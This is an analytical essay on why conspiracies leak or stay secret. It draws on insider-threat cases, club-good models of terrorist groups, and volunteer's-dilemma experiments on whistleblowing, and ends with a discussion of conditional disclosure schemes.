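People who plan something secret usually recruit friends, relatives or people who have passed some test of loyalty, and they tend to apply the same test to everyone. Such a test lowers the average leak probability by removing some of the people most likely to talk. It also leaves the whole group exposed to whatever it fails to detect, so the remaining risk is correlated.

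### What one test does to a whole group

Suppose untested recruits each have a 5% chance of leaking in a given year. A leader's test usually lowers this to 1%, but it has a one-in-four chance of measuring the wrong thing and leaving every recruit's risk at 5%. An outsider who doesn't know whether the test worked should estimate an average risk of 2%. For a plot of 20 people, the yearly chance of exposure is 64% without the test and 30% with it. If the 20 insiders were independent and each had a 2% risk, the chance would be 33%, so most of the improvement comes from the lower average and only three or four points come from the correlation. The correlation matters more in a plot of 200, where it lowers the chance from 98% to 90%.

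The correlation in this example comes entirely from uncertainty about whether the test worked. A blind spot in the test makes people's loyalty correlated only if its size is uncertain, or if some later event affects everyone who got through it.

Most of the evidence on how well such tests work comes from employers. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* collects cases of trusted people turning against nuclear plants, banks, armies and political leaders. Stealing from an employer is different from exposing a plot, but both involve someone who has passed as trustworthy acting against the people who trusted him. Bunn and Sagan find that background checks often miss signs of trouble. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Sometimes there is nothing to find at first. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many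 years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium in 1992.

Smirnov's case seems to be typical. Martin and Mercer (2025) report in *I'm Sorry Dave* that most people known to have betrayed an organisation turned against it after joining, and that little evidence supports many standard personnel security practices. People who join with hostile intentions may be better at avoiding detection, so the known cases may underrepresent them. Still, no test at recruitment can detect a grievance that doesn't exist yet. Later grievances are often shared, because a pay cut or a political crisis affects many people at once.

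A second check adds little if it relies on the same information as the first. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years, but all his formal evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing an officer was laborious, the army was short of officers of his grade, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. Before the attack, an FBI-led task force in Washington followed up his emails to a terrorist abroad. It read those evaluations, interviewed nobody, and repeated his superiors' mistake of clearing him.

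### Two guards with one grievance

In June 1984 the Indian Army entered the Golden Temple complex in Amritsar, the most important site in Sikhism, to remove armed Sikh separatists. The operation, known as Blue Star, killed people and damaged the Akal Takht, one of the complex's holiest buildings. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who had ordered it, had some Sikh bodyguards, and some officials proposed moving them to the outer perimeter of her compound. Bunn and Sagan recount that she refused because she felt she could not claim to be secular after removing one community from her own house. The head of her security later admitted that he had been preparing for an attack from outside.

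On 31 October two of the Sikh guards, Beant Singh and Satwant Singh, shot Indira Gandhi dead as she walked from her house to her office. Beant Singh was a long-standing bodyguard and her personal favourite, while Satwant Singh had only recently joined. According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment, *Kehar Singh & Ors vs State (Delhi Admn.)* (Oza, 1988), they got themselves posted to the same gate. Beant Singh swapped shifts with another officer, and Satwant Singh claimed to have dysentery so that his superiors would give him the sentry booth nearest the latrine. Both men had openly blamed Gandhi for Blue Star.

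Each guard could have warned someone about the other or tried to stop him, so in principle there were two protections at the gate. The guards differed in rank and length of service, but this didn't matter because both held the grievance that led to the attack. Their shared religion alone doesn't explain the attack, since most Sikhs in government service didn't attack anyone.

A shared grievance can greatly reduce the protection that a second guard adds. Suppose that in one year out of fifty, something happens that gives each guard an even chance of turning, and that in other years neither would turn. Each guard then has an average chance of 1% a year. If the two were independent, the chance that both turn in the same year would be one in 10,000. The actual chance is one in 200, because both guards turn in a quarter of the bad years. Adding the second guard therefore halves the risk that every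 guard turns, whereas independence implies that it would divide the risk by a hundred.

A two-person rule can fail in the same way even when neither person has a grievance. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers acted together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, and the managers helped them take £26 million. No background check could have prevented this, and requiring a second manager added little protection because the thieves could threaten both at once.

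Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes involved several trusted people working together. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated such a conspiracy as highly credible. If 50 employees each turned to crime independently with a probability of one in 1,000, only about one in 40 of the cases with any offender would have two or more. The 10% figure is therefore some evidence of correlation, but it doesn't show the cause, because criminals also recruit one another, which would produce conspiracies even if screening had been perfect.

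Earlier work on guards describes the same problem. Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear facility can make it less secure, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare parts, can affect one another's performance. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three explanations, including "common-mode error", in which a single cause defeats several safeguards. The simulation shows that adding guards can reduce security under Sagan's assumptions, but it can't show how often real guards fail together.

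The same correlation helps the plotters. Indira Gandhi's protection depended on at least one of the two guards staying loyal, but their shared grievance made it more likely that both would turn against her. It also made each man less likely to expose the plot, which depended on both keeping quiet.

### Sacrifice, mutual aid and the price of betrayal

Strict religious groups test loyalty by forbidding ordinary pleasures and demanding sacrifices that seem to benefit nobody. In 1992 the economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed an explanation that treats such a group as a club. Members spend much of their time helping one another, for example by running schools, caring for the sick and supporting families who lose an income. The quality of this help depends on how much each member gives, so the club has to keep out people who would take a lot and contribute little. Requiring a sacrifice can keep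 them out if it is harder for them to make than for committed members.

Suppose that membership of a club is worth 10 units to anyone, and that the club requires six hours of useless ritual. Someone who could earn 1 unit an hour elsewhere gives up 6 units and gains by joining, while someone who could earn 2 units an hour would give up 12 and lose by joining. The ritual separates the two kinds of applicant without the club having to find out anything about them. Those who join have the fewest attractive alternatives, and they also have the most time to give and the most to lose by leaving.

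Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, apply this model to violent groups and argue that a club's usual methods also protect it against betrayal. One of their examples is a trade route with checkpoints, each guarded by a member who could rob the convoy. The convoy is safe only if every guard is loyal, just as in most leak models a plot is safe only if every insider stays silent. A group that can screen out potential robbers can keep the road open, and Berman and Laitin think this helps explain why the inexperienced Taliban succeeded where veteran warlords had failed.

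For a secret attack, their condition for a member to stay loyal can be written, with prices set to 1, as

U(αD/N, 1, G + B + C) ≥ U(D + w, 0, G)

U is the member's satisfaction, which depends on his income, whether he does his duty to the group (1 if he does, 0 if he doesn't), and the public goods and services he can enjoy. D is the damage the attack would do, and the model assumes that the intended victim would pay a defector this amount to prevent it. An outside sponsor pays the group a small fraction α of D, which its N members share. The wage a defector could earn elsewhere is w. G is government services, which everyone receives, C is the club's own services, and B is the benefit members get from a successful attack. A defector loses both B and C.

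This is the defection constraint. It is easiest to interpret if the benefits simply add up. Writing v for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, a member stays loyal as long as

D ≤ (v + B + C − w) / (1 − α/N)

If v, B and C add up to 50, w is 20 and α/N is 0.01, members stay loyal until D exceeds about 30. If the club improves its services by 10, this limit rises to about 40. If outside wages rise by 10, it falls to about 20. Government services cancel out in this simplified version, but in the full model they reduce loyalty, because someone who already has a good public clinic gains less from the club's.

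Loyalty is harder to maintain when the target is more valuable, because a defector could collect all of D while a loyal member receives only a small part of it. A leak probability taken from one kind of secret may therefore be wrong for another. Grimes used the same p for a suppressed cancer cure as for a faked moon landing, but under the defection constraint p should rise with what somebody would pay for the information. A government would presumably pay a great deal to be warned of a coup. But the plotters' own prize is also larger in a coup, so the overall effect on loyalty depends on how they divide it.

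The constraint also implies that members' decisions to defect are correlated. If all members have the same outside wage and value the club equally, they would all refuse an offer until D reaches the same limit, and all accept one above it. Real members differ, so the change would be less abrupt, but screening for people with poor alternatives makes members' outside wages more similar, which brings their limits closer together.

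Anything that improves those alternatives for everyone can then weaken the whole group. In the early 1970s Fatah, the main Palestinian faction, wanted to retire Black September, a violent cell that had become a liability. Berman and Laitin describe how Fatah found the members steady jobs, apartments and brides in Beirut, after which the cell stopped operating. Fatah was the cell's parent organisation, so the case is evidence about what keeps members in a violent group, not about whether they would inform on it. Berman and Laitin also cite Egypt, where President Nasser nationalised the Muslim Brotherhood's social services and its activity declined. Nasser imprisoned its leaders at the same time, so the case doesn't show how much the loss of services mattered.

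### What the attack data show

Berman and Laitin can't observe offers to defectors or count betrayals, so they test the model indirectly. If clubs are better at preventing defection, they should be able to attempt more valuable attacks. Berman and Laitin measure an attack's value by the number of people it kills. They compare groups active in Israel, Palestine and Lebanon, and decide which ones provided social services using descriptions in an existing database, whose compilers did not have the club model in mind.

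| Group | Social services | Deaths per attack, 1968–2006 | Deaths per suicide attack, 1981–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas | Yes | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Hezbollah | Yes | 5.0 | 17.3 |
| Palestinian Islamic Jihad | No | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine | No | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Fatah/PLO | No | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Al-Aqsa Martyrs | No | not listed | 2.8 |
| Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine | No | 1.0 | not listed |

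The first column of deaths covers international attacks, in which Hamas and Hezbollah together average 5.4 deaths per attack, compared with 2.3 for the other groups. The second covers all recorded suicide attacks by the groups concerned, and the averages there are 11.4 and 3.3. The 3.3 also includes one attack by the Syrian Social Nationalist Party in which no deaths were recorded. The service providers, Hamas and Hezbollah, were therefore two to three times as lethal as the other groups.

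The most informative comparison is between Hamas and Islamic Jihad, which Berman and Laitin regard as sharing a theology. Only Hamas had a network of schools, clinics and welfare services. It killed about twice as many people per attack as Islamic Jihad did overall, and 1.8 times as many per suicide attack. If theology alone explained lethality, the two groups should have been about equally deadly.

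These differences are based on only six groups. The overall gap of 3.1 deaths per attack has a standard error of 1.67, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Allowing for similarities between attacks by the same group gives a smaller standard error, but that method tends to be unreliable with so few groups. If services made no difference, the two providers would still rank first and second by chance one time in 15. The suicide attack data look stronger, with a gap of 8.1 and a standard error of 3.8. But much of that gap comes from Hezbollah, whose average is very uncertain, and the same two organisations lead both rankings, so the second result is only partly new evidence.

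Lethality depends on more than loyalty. Berman and Laitin argue that size doesn't explain why Hamas and Hezbollah were so deadly, since Fatah would then have been deadlier than Hamas. Training is harder to dismiss. Ray (2019), in *Applications of the Club Model to the Economics of Terrorism*, cites earlier research on members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad who spent a year with Hezbollah in Lebanon. After they returned in 1993, casualties per attack by the two groups rose from about two to around ten. Islamic Jihad had no comparable social services, so better services can't explain its increased lethality. Skill might also account for some of Hezbollah's greater lethality.

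The model does worse at predicting which groups choose suicide attacks. Berman and Laitin see such attacks as a way to reach well-defended targets where the temptation to defect is high, so they expect clubs to use suicide attacks more often. Between 1980 and 2002, suicide attacks made up 35% of Hamas's attacks and 16% of those by the Palestinian groups without social services. But Islamic Jihad's share was also 35%. Berman and Laitin concede that theology and indoctrination may have a role. They also suggest that Islamic Jihad, which had no political ambitions, lost less when a member died.

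In other cases, the effects of creed and organisation are difficult to separate. Iannaccone and Berman, in *Religious extremism*, argue that militant sects owe their success much more to how they organise than to what they believe. They note that the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, a non-religious group, carried out more suicide attacks than any other organisation. The Tigers show that theology isn't necessary for such attacks, but they fit the club model poorly because, according to Berman and Laitin, they didn't reserve social services for members. In Iraq, suicide attacks by al-Qaeda killed an average of 39 people, compared with 10 for those by former Baathists and allied Sunni groups. This fits the idea that religious radicals are more dependable, but Berman and Laitin say little is known about what services al-Qaeda's recruits received.

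A few of their cases concern betrayal. The Jewish Underground, an Israeli terrorist group of the 1980s, had a violent theology but provided few social services, and Israeli intelligence infiltrated it easily. Strong groups have had defectors as well. Jamal al-Fadl left al-Qaeda and, from 1996, gave American authorities information that led to four convictions, in return for protection and rewards. A captured al-Qaeda source also gave interrogators information that led to the death in 2006 of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the group's leader in Iraq. Members of carefully selected groups therefore do sometimes talk, but we can't estimate how often from these cases, because nobody has counted the members who had similar opportunities and kept quiet.

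The model also seems to predict that poor people should make the most reliable members, but studies of Palestinian militants have found that leaders and suicide attackers had roughly the same incomes as their neighbours and more education. Berman and Laitin reply that groups choose the most capable people they can trust for difficult attacks. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both poor and well-educated attackers would be consistent with it.

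Ray's later test results are broadly consistent with the model. Using data on terrorist attacks worldwide from 2007 to 2013, he finds that indicators of sacrifice and social service provision have a significant effect on the amount of terrorism, including suicide attacks. His indicators describe countries rather than particular groups, and he also relates attacks to conditions such as inequality and group grievances. Such conditions could lead to violence for many reasons besides members' loyalty, so the result is weaker evidence about betrayal than a comparison between groups would be.

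Ray also studies alliances among 255 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2014. He estimates that a religious group with five allies killed 56% more people per attack than one with none, whereas secular groups gained modestly from their first few allies and lost from having more than five. He attributes the difference to the greater commitment of religious groups' members. But allies may also pass on weapons and techniques, as Hezbollah did, and religious groups might have had better teachers. His study has the same weakness as the original test, because it infers loyalty from deaths.

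On balance, the evidence supports a connection between social services and lethality, though the sample is small and other explanations are possible. It supports the defection constraint only if deadlier attacks are possible because fewer members betray them. None of these tests estimates the probability of a leak or measures the correlation between members' loyalties.

### Conviction as a cause of leaks

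In the defection constraint, people betray a group because they would be better off outside it. Many of the best-known leakers had other motives. Buxtun complained repeatedly about the Tuskegee study, and Whitehurst about the FBI laboratory. Both seem to have acted because they thought something was wrong, and they had no obvious reward for persisting when they were so often ignored.

The constraint can account for members who expose the plot out of duty by changing the sign of v, the satisfaction of doing one's duty to the group. Berman and Laitin assume that v is positive, but it turns negative for a member who comes to believe that duty requires exposing the plot. In the numerical example, suppose duty accounts for 30 of the 50 units that keep a member loyal. If it changes from +30 to −30, the total falls from 50 to −10, and the member would talk even without being paid. Conviction therefore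 makes the constraint easier to satisfy while the member believes in the plot, but can make it impossible to satisfy if the member turns against it.

Choosing true believers may not make a plot safe, because a leader who visibly betrays their shared belief affects them all at once. Someone who joined for the cause will probably care if the leader abandons it, while someone who joined for the money may not. Operation Blue Star had a similar effect in the Indian army. After troops occupied the Golden Temple, thousands of Sikh soldiers mutinied, although many more stayed at their posts. Mutiny is not the same as leaking, but the episode shows how quickly one event can change the behaviour of people who had served reliably.

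Suppose that 30 insiders share a creed and that each has a 0.2% chance of leaking in an ordinary year. In one year out of twenty, the leader does something that violates the creed, and each insider's chance rises to 20%. Each insider's average chance is therefore about 1.2% a year. If the insiders leaked independently at that average rate, the chance of exposure in a year would be about 30%. With the shared creed, it is about 6% in an ordinary year and almost 100% in a crisis year, or about 10.5% overall. The creed still protects the secret in most years, but nearly half of the risk comes from the rare crisis.

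In a year of crisis, six of the 30 insiders would talk on average, and the chance that at least five would talk is about 75%, so the plot would probably be exposed even if that took several leaks.

Years of silence are weak evidence about this danger. The group in the example has a 60% chance of going ten years without a crisis, and its members would seem extremely reliable throughout. They may not learn what the leader really intends until there is an attempt to seize power. Followers who joined to defend a constitution, for example, might discover that he plans to overthrow it. But they would have to recognise this as a betrayal, and a leader who controls what they hear may be able to persuade them that the creed demands it.

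It can be hard to predict whether a belief will lead someone to join a plot or try to stop it. At the trial over Indira Gandhi's murder, the prosecution described Kehar Singh, an uncle of Beant Singh's wife, as a religious fanatic who had drawn both guards into the plot. His lawyers argued that he was a devout older man who had spent time with Beant Singh to talk him out of anything drastic. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, but both sides had used the same faith to explain his conduct.

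For the plot of 30, one more believer adds about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of exposure. As in the two-type model, a recruit with the same average leak probability who doesn't share the creed adds more, about 1.1 points. The difference comes from ordinary years, when believers very rarely leak but the outside recruit is as likely to leak as in any other year.

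## Mutual surveillance and insiders who wait for one another

Insiders with no shared beliefs or grievances may still act alike if each one's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. A conspiracy with many private doubters can stay secret for years because the doubters fear one another or because each is waiting for someone else to speak. This silence doesn't require loyalty, and it can end quickly if expectations change.

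### Doubters who hide from one another

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's real wishes under social pressure. Doubters in a plot have reason to do this when any colleague might report them to the leader. Suppose half the members privately want the plot to fail, and one of them is looking for an ally. The doubter gains 1 unit by sounding out a colleague who also has doubts, but loses 4 units if the colleague is loyal and reports the conversation. Sounding out a colleague is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the colleague has doubts is above 80%. Here it is about 50%, so nobody tries, and the group looks the same as one in which everybody is loyal.

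Doubters may also misread the silence around them. Suppose that 40% of people with doubts would voice them in an ordinary workplace, but only 2% would in the plot. Someone who starts by giving a colleague a 50% chance of having doubts, and then hears none, should lower the estimate to 37.5% in the workplace but only to 49.5% in the plot. A doubter who interprets silence in the plot as they would at work will treat it as stronger evidence of loyalty than it is. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, distinguishes it from a problem that better information would not solve, in which people may know that their colleagues agree with them and still refuse to be among the few who say so openly.

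Fear of colleagues explains why doubters don't confer, but it is less able to explain why none of them goes straight to an outsider, since that needs nobody's help. For fear to prevent that, a doubter must also expect the plotters to work out who talked, and in a small group they often can. In *Snitches Get Stitches*, Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) reviewed cases from a British whistleblowing charity and found that in most of them only a few people had known about the wrongdoing, and sometimes only one. Encrypted messaging does little to protect an informant who is one of five possible suspects. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues also point out that low-level employees may punish a whistleblower without orders if they believe that managers tacitly approve. One of their examples is a woman at a Scottish government department who was tied up and gagged after complaining about sexism.

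If the plotters can only guess who talked, each suspect's chance of being blamed falls as the group grows. This gives insiders in larger groups more reason to talk, so a new recruit could raise everyone else's leak probability as well as adding another person who might leak. The independent model omits this effect because it holds p fixed at every group size.

### Holding one another's secrets

Members of a criminal group sometimes let colleagues hold damaging information about them. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, model why they might do so and the risk it creates. Each member has some verifiable information, such as an identity, a hiding place or evidence of a crime. If Ann reveals hers to Bob, he can punish her for failing to do her share of the work, so she has more reason to cooperate. But if the police catch Bob, they also find Ann.

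Their worked example has four members, and the group loses 2 units for each one the police detect. A member who has revealed information to somebody else becomes more cooperative, which is worth 1 unit to the group. Suppose the police have a one-in-four chance of finding each member independently. If Ann confides in Bob, her risk of detection rises by the chance that the police find him but would not otherwise have found her, which is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. The group's expected loss is twice that, or 3/8 of a unit, which is less than the 1 unit it gains from her cooperation. The group does best by forming two pairs whose members hold each other's secrets, which raises each member's risk of detection from 25% to 44%.

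The police have a 68% chance of catching at least one of the four whether or not the members share secrets, because the links matter only after somebody has been caught. Sharing does raise the expected number of people they find, from 1 to 1.75. In this example, sharing secrets adds nothing to the risk if one arrest is enough to expose the plot, but it harms a group that could otherwise have survived losing a member.

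Pairs are best for the group when its members are about equally easy to detect. If the risk for two of the four rose above 7/16 while the other two stayed at 1/4, the riskier two would do better to confide in one of the safer members than in each other. In the full model, large differences in risk produce a hierarchy in which one or two of the least detectable members hold information about the most detectable ones. Baccara and Bar-Isaac think this may help explain why the Mafia seems to have been centralised while many terrorist groups have used small cells.

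The structure also depends on how the authorities investigate. Investigating all members equally is the best policy if it discourages them from sharing any information. If the group would respond by forming pairs, the authorities do better to ignore one member and divide their effort equally among the rest. The others then have a reason to confide in that member, and the resulting hierarchy supports less cooperation than the pairs would have.

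Nobody in this model chooses to inform, so it bears on leaks only indirectly. Members have less reason to talk if they fear punishment by a colleague, but they can do more damage by talking if they hold several people's secrets. Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) describes an analysis of two criminal groups, a Camorra clan and a Russian–Italian group, that provides some evidence for the link between dangerous information and cooperation. Members who had shared information about violent acts were in contact more often, and such sharing predicted contact better than kinship did, even in the Camorra. The result fits the model, but people who carry out violent jobs together also have to discuss them, so the cooperation may have come before the shared secrets.

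### Waiting for somebody else to speak

Even an insider who wants the plot exposed, and fears nobody in particular, may prefer that someone else take the risk. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, one person's sacrifice is enough to benefit a whole group. *Let George Do It* connects the game to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that the larger a group is, the less likely it is to provide itself with even a minimal amount of a collective good.

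Suppose that N insiders all want the plot to fail. Exposure is worth b to each of them, whoever causes it, and anyone who speaks loses c, which is less than b. An insider who speaks therefore gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 speaks, and nothing otherwise. If each insider stays silent with probability q, the expected value of silence is b × (1 − q^(N−1)).

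In a symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same q and nobody gains by changing it, speaking and silence must be equally attractive:

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody speaks is q^N, which is

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when speaking costs half as much as exposure is worth.

| Insiders who want exposure | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that somebody speaks |
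|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% |
| 10 | 7% | 54% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 51% |

A single insider with these payoffs would certainly speak. Adding a second lowers the chance of exposure from 100% to 75%, and adding a third lowers it by another ten percentage points. Each further insider lowers the chance again, but never below 1 − c/b, which is 50% here. Someone who measured each insider's leak probability in pairs and put it into the formula that assumes independence would expect ten insiders to expose the plot 99.9% of the time.

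The insiders in this equilibrium still choose independently, so the correlation ρ is zero. The usual calculation fails because p shrinks as the group grows, which is easy to mistake for correlation in data from groups of different sizes. Correlation arises if speaking is more dangerous in some plots than in others. A threat from the leader raises c for everybody at once, and if c rises above b, nobody speaks.

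The game also has N other equilibria, one for each insider, in which that insider speaks and the rest rely on them to do it. Exposure is then certain, but the insiders would need some way to settle who will speak, and they can't discuss it if they are hiding their doubts from one another.

Hidden doubts can also make exposure more likely. In this game, a doubter who thinks everyone else is loyal would speak, because there is nobody to wait for. If two insiders each believe they are the only doubter, both speak and exposure is certain, whereas the chance of exposure is 75% if each knows about the other. The same mistaken belief protects the plot when a report needs support from colleagues, because a doubter who expects no support has little reason to come forward.

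The fall in exposure risk in the table also depends on the cost of speaking staying fixed as insiders are added. Suppose instead that the plotters punish one suspect at random, so that c/b is 1/N. With two insiders, c/b is still one half and the chance of exposure is still 75%, but with ten, c/b drops to one tenth and the chance rises to 92%. Another doubter can therefore help or harm the plot, depending on how easily the plotters can identify an informant.

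### Experiments on waiting

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, paid people to play the game in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 over 20 rounds. As the theory predicts, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, the opposite of what the equilibrium implies.

Goeree and colleagues explain the difference by adding random variation to people's choices, in what game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium. People still tend to pick the better option, but sometimes pick the worse one, especially when the difference is small. In the usual version, the chance that someone speaks is

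p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/μ)), where d = b × (1 − p)^(N−1) − c

Here d is the advantage of speaking over silence, and μ is the amount of noise. Speaking is never worse than silence by more than c, however large the group, so p never falls below 1/(1 + e^(c/μ)). Because of this minimum, somebody in a large enough group will almost certainly speak. If b is 1, c is 0.5 and μ is 0.2, noise leaves the chance that two insiders expose the plot at 75%, but raises the chance for ten from 54% to 85%.

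A larger experiment also contradicts the simple equilibrium. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. A volunteer paid 5 or 8 euros to secure 10 euros for everyone in the group.

| Group size | Volunteered, cost 5 euros | Equilibrium, cost 5 euros | Volunteered, cost 8 euros | Equilibrium, cost 8 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
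| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 39 | 23% | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The prediction was accurate only for groups of three at the lower cost. About two thirds of those groups had a volunteer, compared with 41% of the groups of three at the higher cost. All 16 of the larger groups had at least one volunteer, which would have had a chance of less than one in ten million under the equilibrium. The higher cost significantly reduced volunteering only in groups of three.

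People did hold back somewhat in larger groups, at least when groups of 15 are compared with groups of 3. At the lower cost, 31% of people volunteered in groups of 3 and 20% in groups of 15. If people in a group of 15 had volunteered at the 31% rate, the chance that nobody would volunteer would be 0.4%. At their actual rate, it is 3.5%. Waiting therefore made silence about nine times as likely, but still very unlikely.

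In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in games where people could give money to a recipient. Each person gave less often when others could also give, but the recipient ended up better off.

*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to whistleblowing, and its result is less reassuring. One player proposes how to share a pot of money. Insiders know the pot's size and outsiders don't, but the outsiders can reject an offer that looks unfair. If the pot is small, an insider gains by revealing this, because the outsiders might otherwise reject a reasonable offer. If the pot is large, revealing it can help only the outsiders.

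When exposure depended on one insider, close to 60% spoke, whatever the size of the pot. When a second insider could also speak, the share fell to 20% for large pots, where the only motive was to help others. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the two speaks is 36% if they choose independently, and at most 40% however their choices are related. Adding an insider therefore made exposure less likely, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts. With small pots, Choo and colleagues found no such drop in the share who spoke, even though speaking had a cost and each insider could have left it to the other. If both spoke independently at about 60%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 84%.

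This difference matters for plots, because an insider who exposes a coup may be acting mainly for other people's benefit. Going from one potential informant to two may then add little protection against a plot, or even reduce it. Judging by the other experiments, going from three to fifteen seems much more likely to help. None of them involved a risk of prison or death, and the participants had no loyalty to a leader, so the rates at which they spoke up can't be applied to a conspiracy.

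People who can wait for someone else to act also tend to wait a long time. Kopányi-Peuker cites an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit everyone. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and in roughly two thirds of those, the investment came in the last moments. The participants could see how much time they had left, but insiders in a plot may not know when the leader will act, so those who plan to speak at the last moment might miss it.

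### Silence that breaks suddenly

When a lone accuser would be ignored or crushed, the effect is the opposite, and each person becomes more willing to speak as others do. Small differences between groups can then lead to very different outcomes. Imagine ten insiders, two of whom would each speak once one other person had. A third would need to see two people speak first, a fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. As things stand, nobody speaks. If either of the two boldest became willing to go first, all ten would speak. But if the third insider also needed to see three people speak instead of two, only the two boldest would speak.

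Kuran used thresholds of this kind to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who hid their opposition made the old order look stable, and when they opposed it openly, they encouraged others to do the same. An outsider who knew only the ten insiders' average willingness to speak could not tell whether to expect silence, two accusers or ten.

The accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein show a similar change. According to Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, rumours about him had circulated for years, but few victims spoke out because they feared legal costs, exclusion from work and social stigma. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that he had paid off at least eight women over some thirty years of allegations. Dozens of other women then accused him. Many of the victims knew things that could expose him, although they were not his fellow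 conspirators, and their decisions to speak out depended on whether they expected others to believe them.

How much tipping matters depends on how many insiders must speak before a plot is exposed. If one is enough, the plot is exposed once the boldest insider speaks, and the nine who follow only confirm what the authorities already know. If exposure takes several witnesses, as in Hagen's cases of ignored disclosures, the plot is exposed only if enough of the nine also speak.

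### Publishing names only together

One remedy is to let people commit to speaking without exposing them until enough others have committed. In 2012, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed an information escrow, which stores allegations and releases them only when specified corroboration arrives. Cashman studies a version for public statements, called a Social Assurance Contract. An administrator collects signatures in private and publishes the names together once they reach a set number. If too few people sign, nobody outside learns who did.

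The model begins with a core of people who will speak whatever happens. Everyone else gains e from having their name on the statement but loses an amount that shrinks as more people join. In one example, e is 0.4 and the loss is 1 minus the share of the whole population that has spoken. Conditions for speaking range from 0 to 1, and both the core and the number of potential supporters grow as conditions improve.

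At a rating of about 0.643, the core is 49% of the population, and the total would reach 71% if everyone willing joined in. A person who speaks openly with only the core faces a penalty of 0.51 and ends up 0.11 worse off. If all the potential supporters speak, the penalty falls to 0.29 and each is 0.11 better off. The situation is therefore stable both when everyone outside the core stays silent and when all potential supporters speak, and which outcome occurs depends only on what people expect others to do.

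To work out which will happen, Cashman assumes that people judge the conditions slightly differently and can't be sure what others have seen. As these differences become very small, someone undecided between speaking and staying silent treats every level of participation by the others as equally likely. People therefore speak if they would gain on average across those levels. The average gain becomes positive at 0.643 with open expression and at 0.618 with the contract. The contract's figure is lower because it protects signers when too few others join.

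The improvement is small, partly because each signer loses 0.02 whether or not the names are ever published. Reducing this loss to 0.005 lowers the contract's cutoff to about 0.56. The result also depends on the threshold for publication, which in this example is 60% of the population. A higher threshold protects signers better if the names are published but makes publication less likely.

Several of the model's conditions would be hard to meet inside a plot. Its favourable conditions require a committed core that can reach the publication threshold alone, but a leader who chooses insiders for their loyalty is unlikely to include such a core. Signers must also trust the administrator, because a leader could offer a false contract to identify doubters, and signing one could do them severe harm. In another of Cashman's numerical examples, the trust formula implies that the contract is better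 than speaking openly only if signers are more than 96% sure that it is genuine.

Loyal insiders might also sign in bad faith and then deny the statement as soon as it appears. If ten sincere signers are enough to protect one another, but up to three signers might be acting in bad faith, the threshold has to be thirteen.

Cashman also says a different model is needed when one report is enough or when only the first reporter receives a reward. Other people's participation may then discourage an insider from speaking, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The contract could delay exposure if someone who would otherwise have spoken alone signs it and waits for the rest. It is most useful against plots that have already survived isolated warnings, or when nobody would believe a single witness. AI companies are one possible setting for the contract.

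### Colleagues who would have to give evidence

Even after somebody has reported wrongdoing, others may hesitate to confirm it. In Ercole's health service model, colleagues who support a whistleblower have to give evidence about events in which they may themselves have been involved. They support a report only if the wrongdoing is more serious than a cutoff:

[k + h + Δ × s/(1 − s)] / B

B is the credit a supporter gets per unit of severity if managers accept the report, k is the effort of supporting it, and h is the expected harm from having one's own conduct investigated. Δ is how much worse it is to have supported a rejected report than to have stayed silent, and s is the share of colleagues whose support would persuade managers.

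Suppose B is 1, k is 0.1, h is 0.3 and Δ is 0.2. If half the colleagues must support the report, the cutoff is 0.6. If 80% must support it, the cutoff rises to 1.2, because each colleague is less confident that enough others will join. An amnesty for witnesses would remove h and lower both cutoffs by 0.3.

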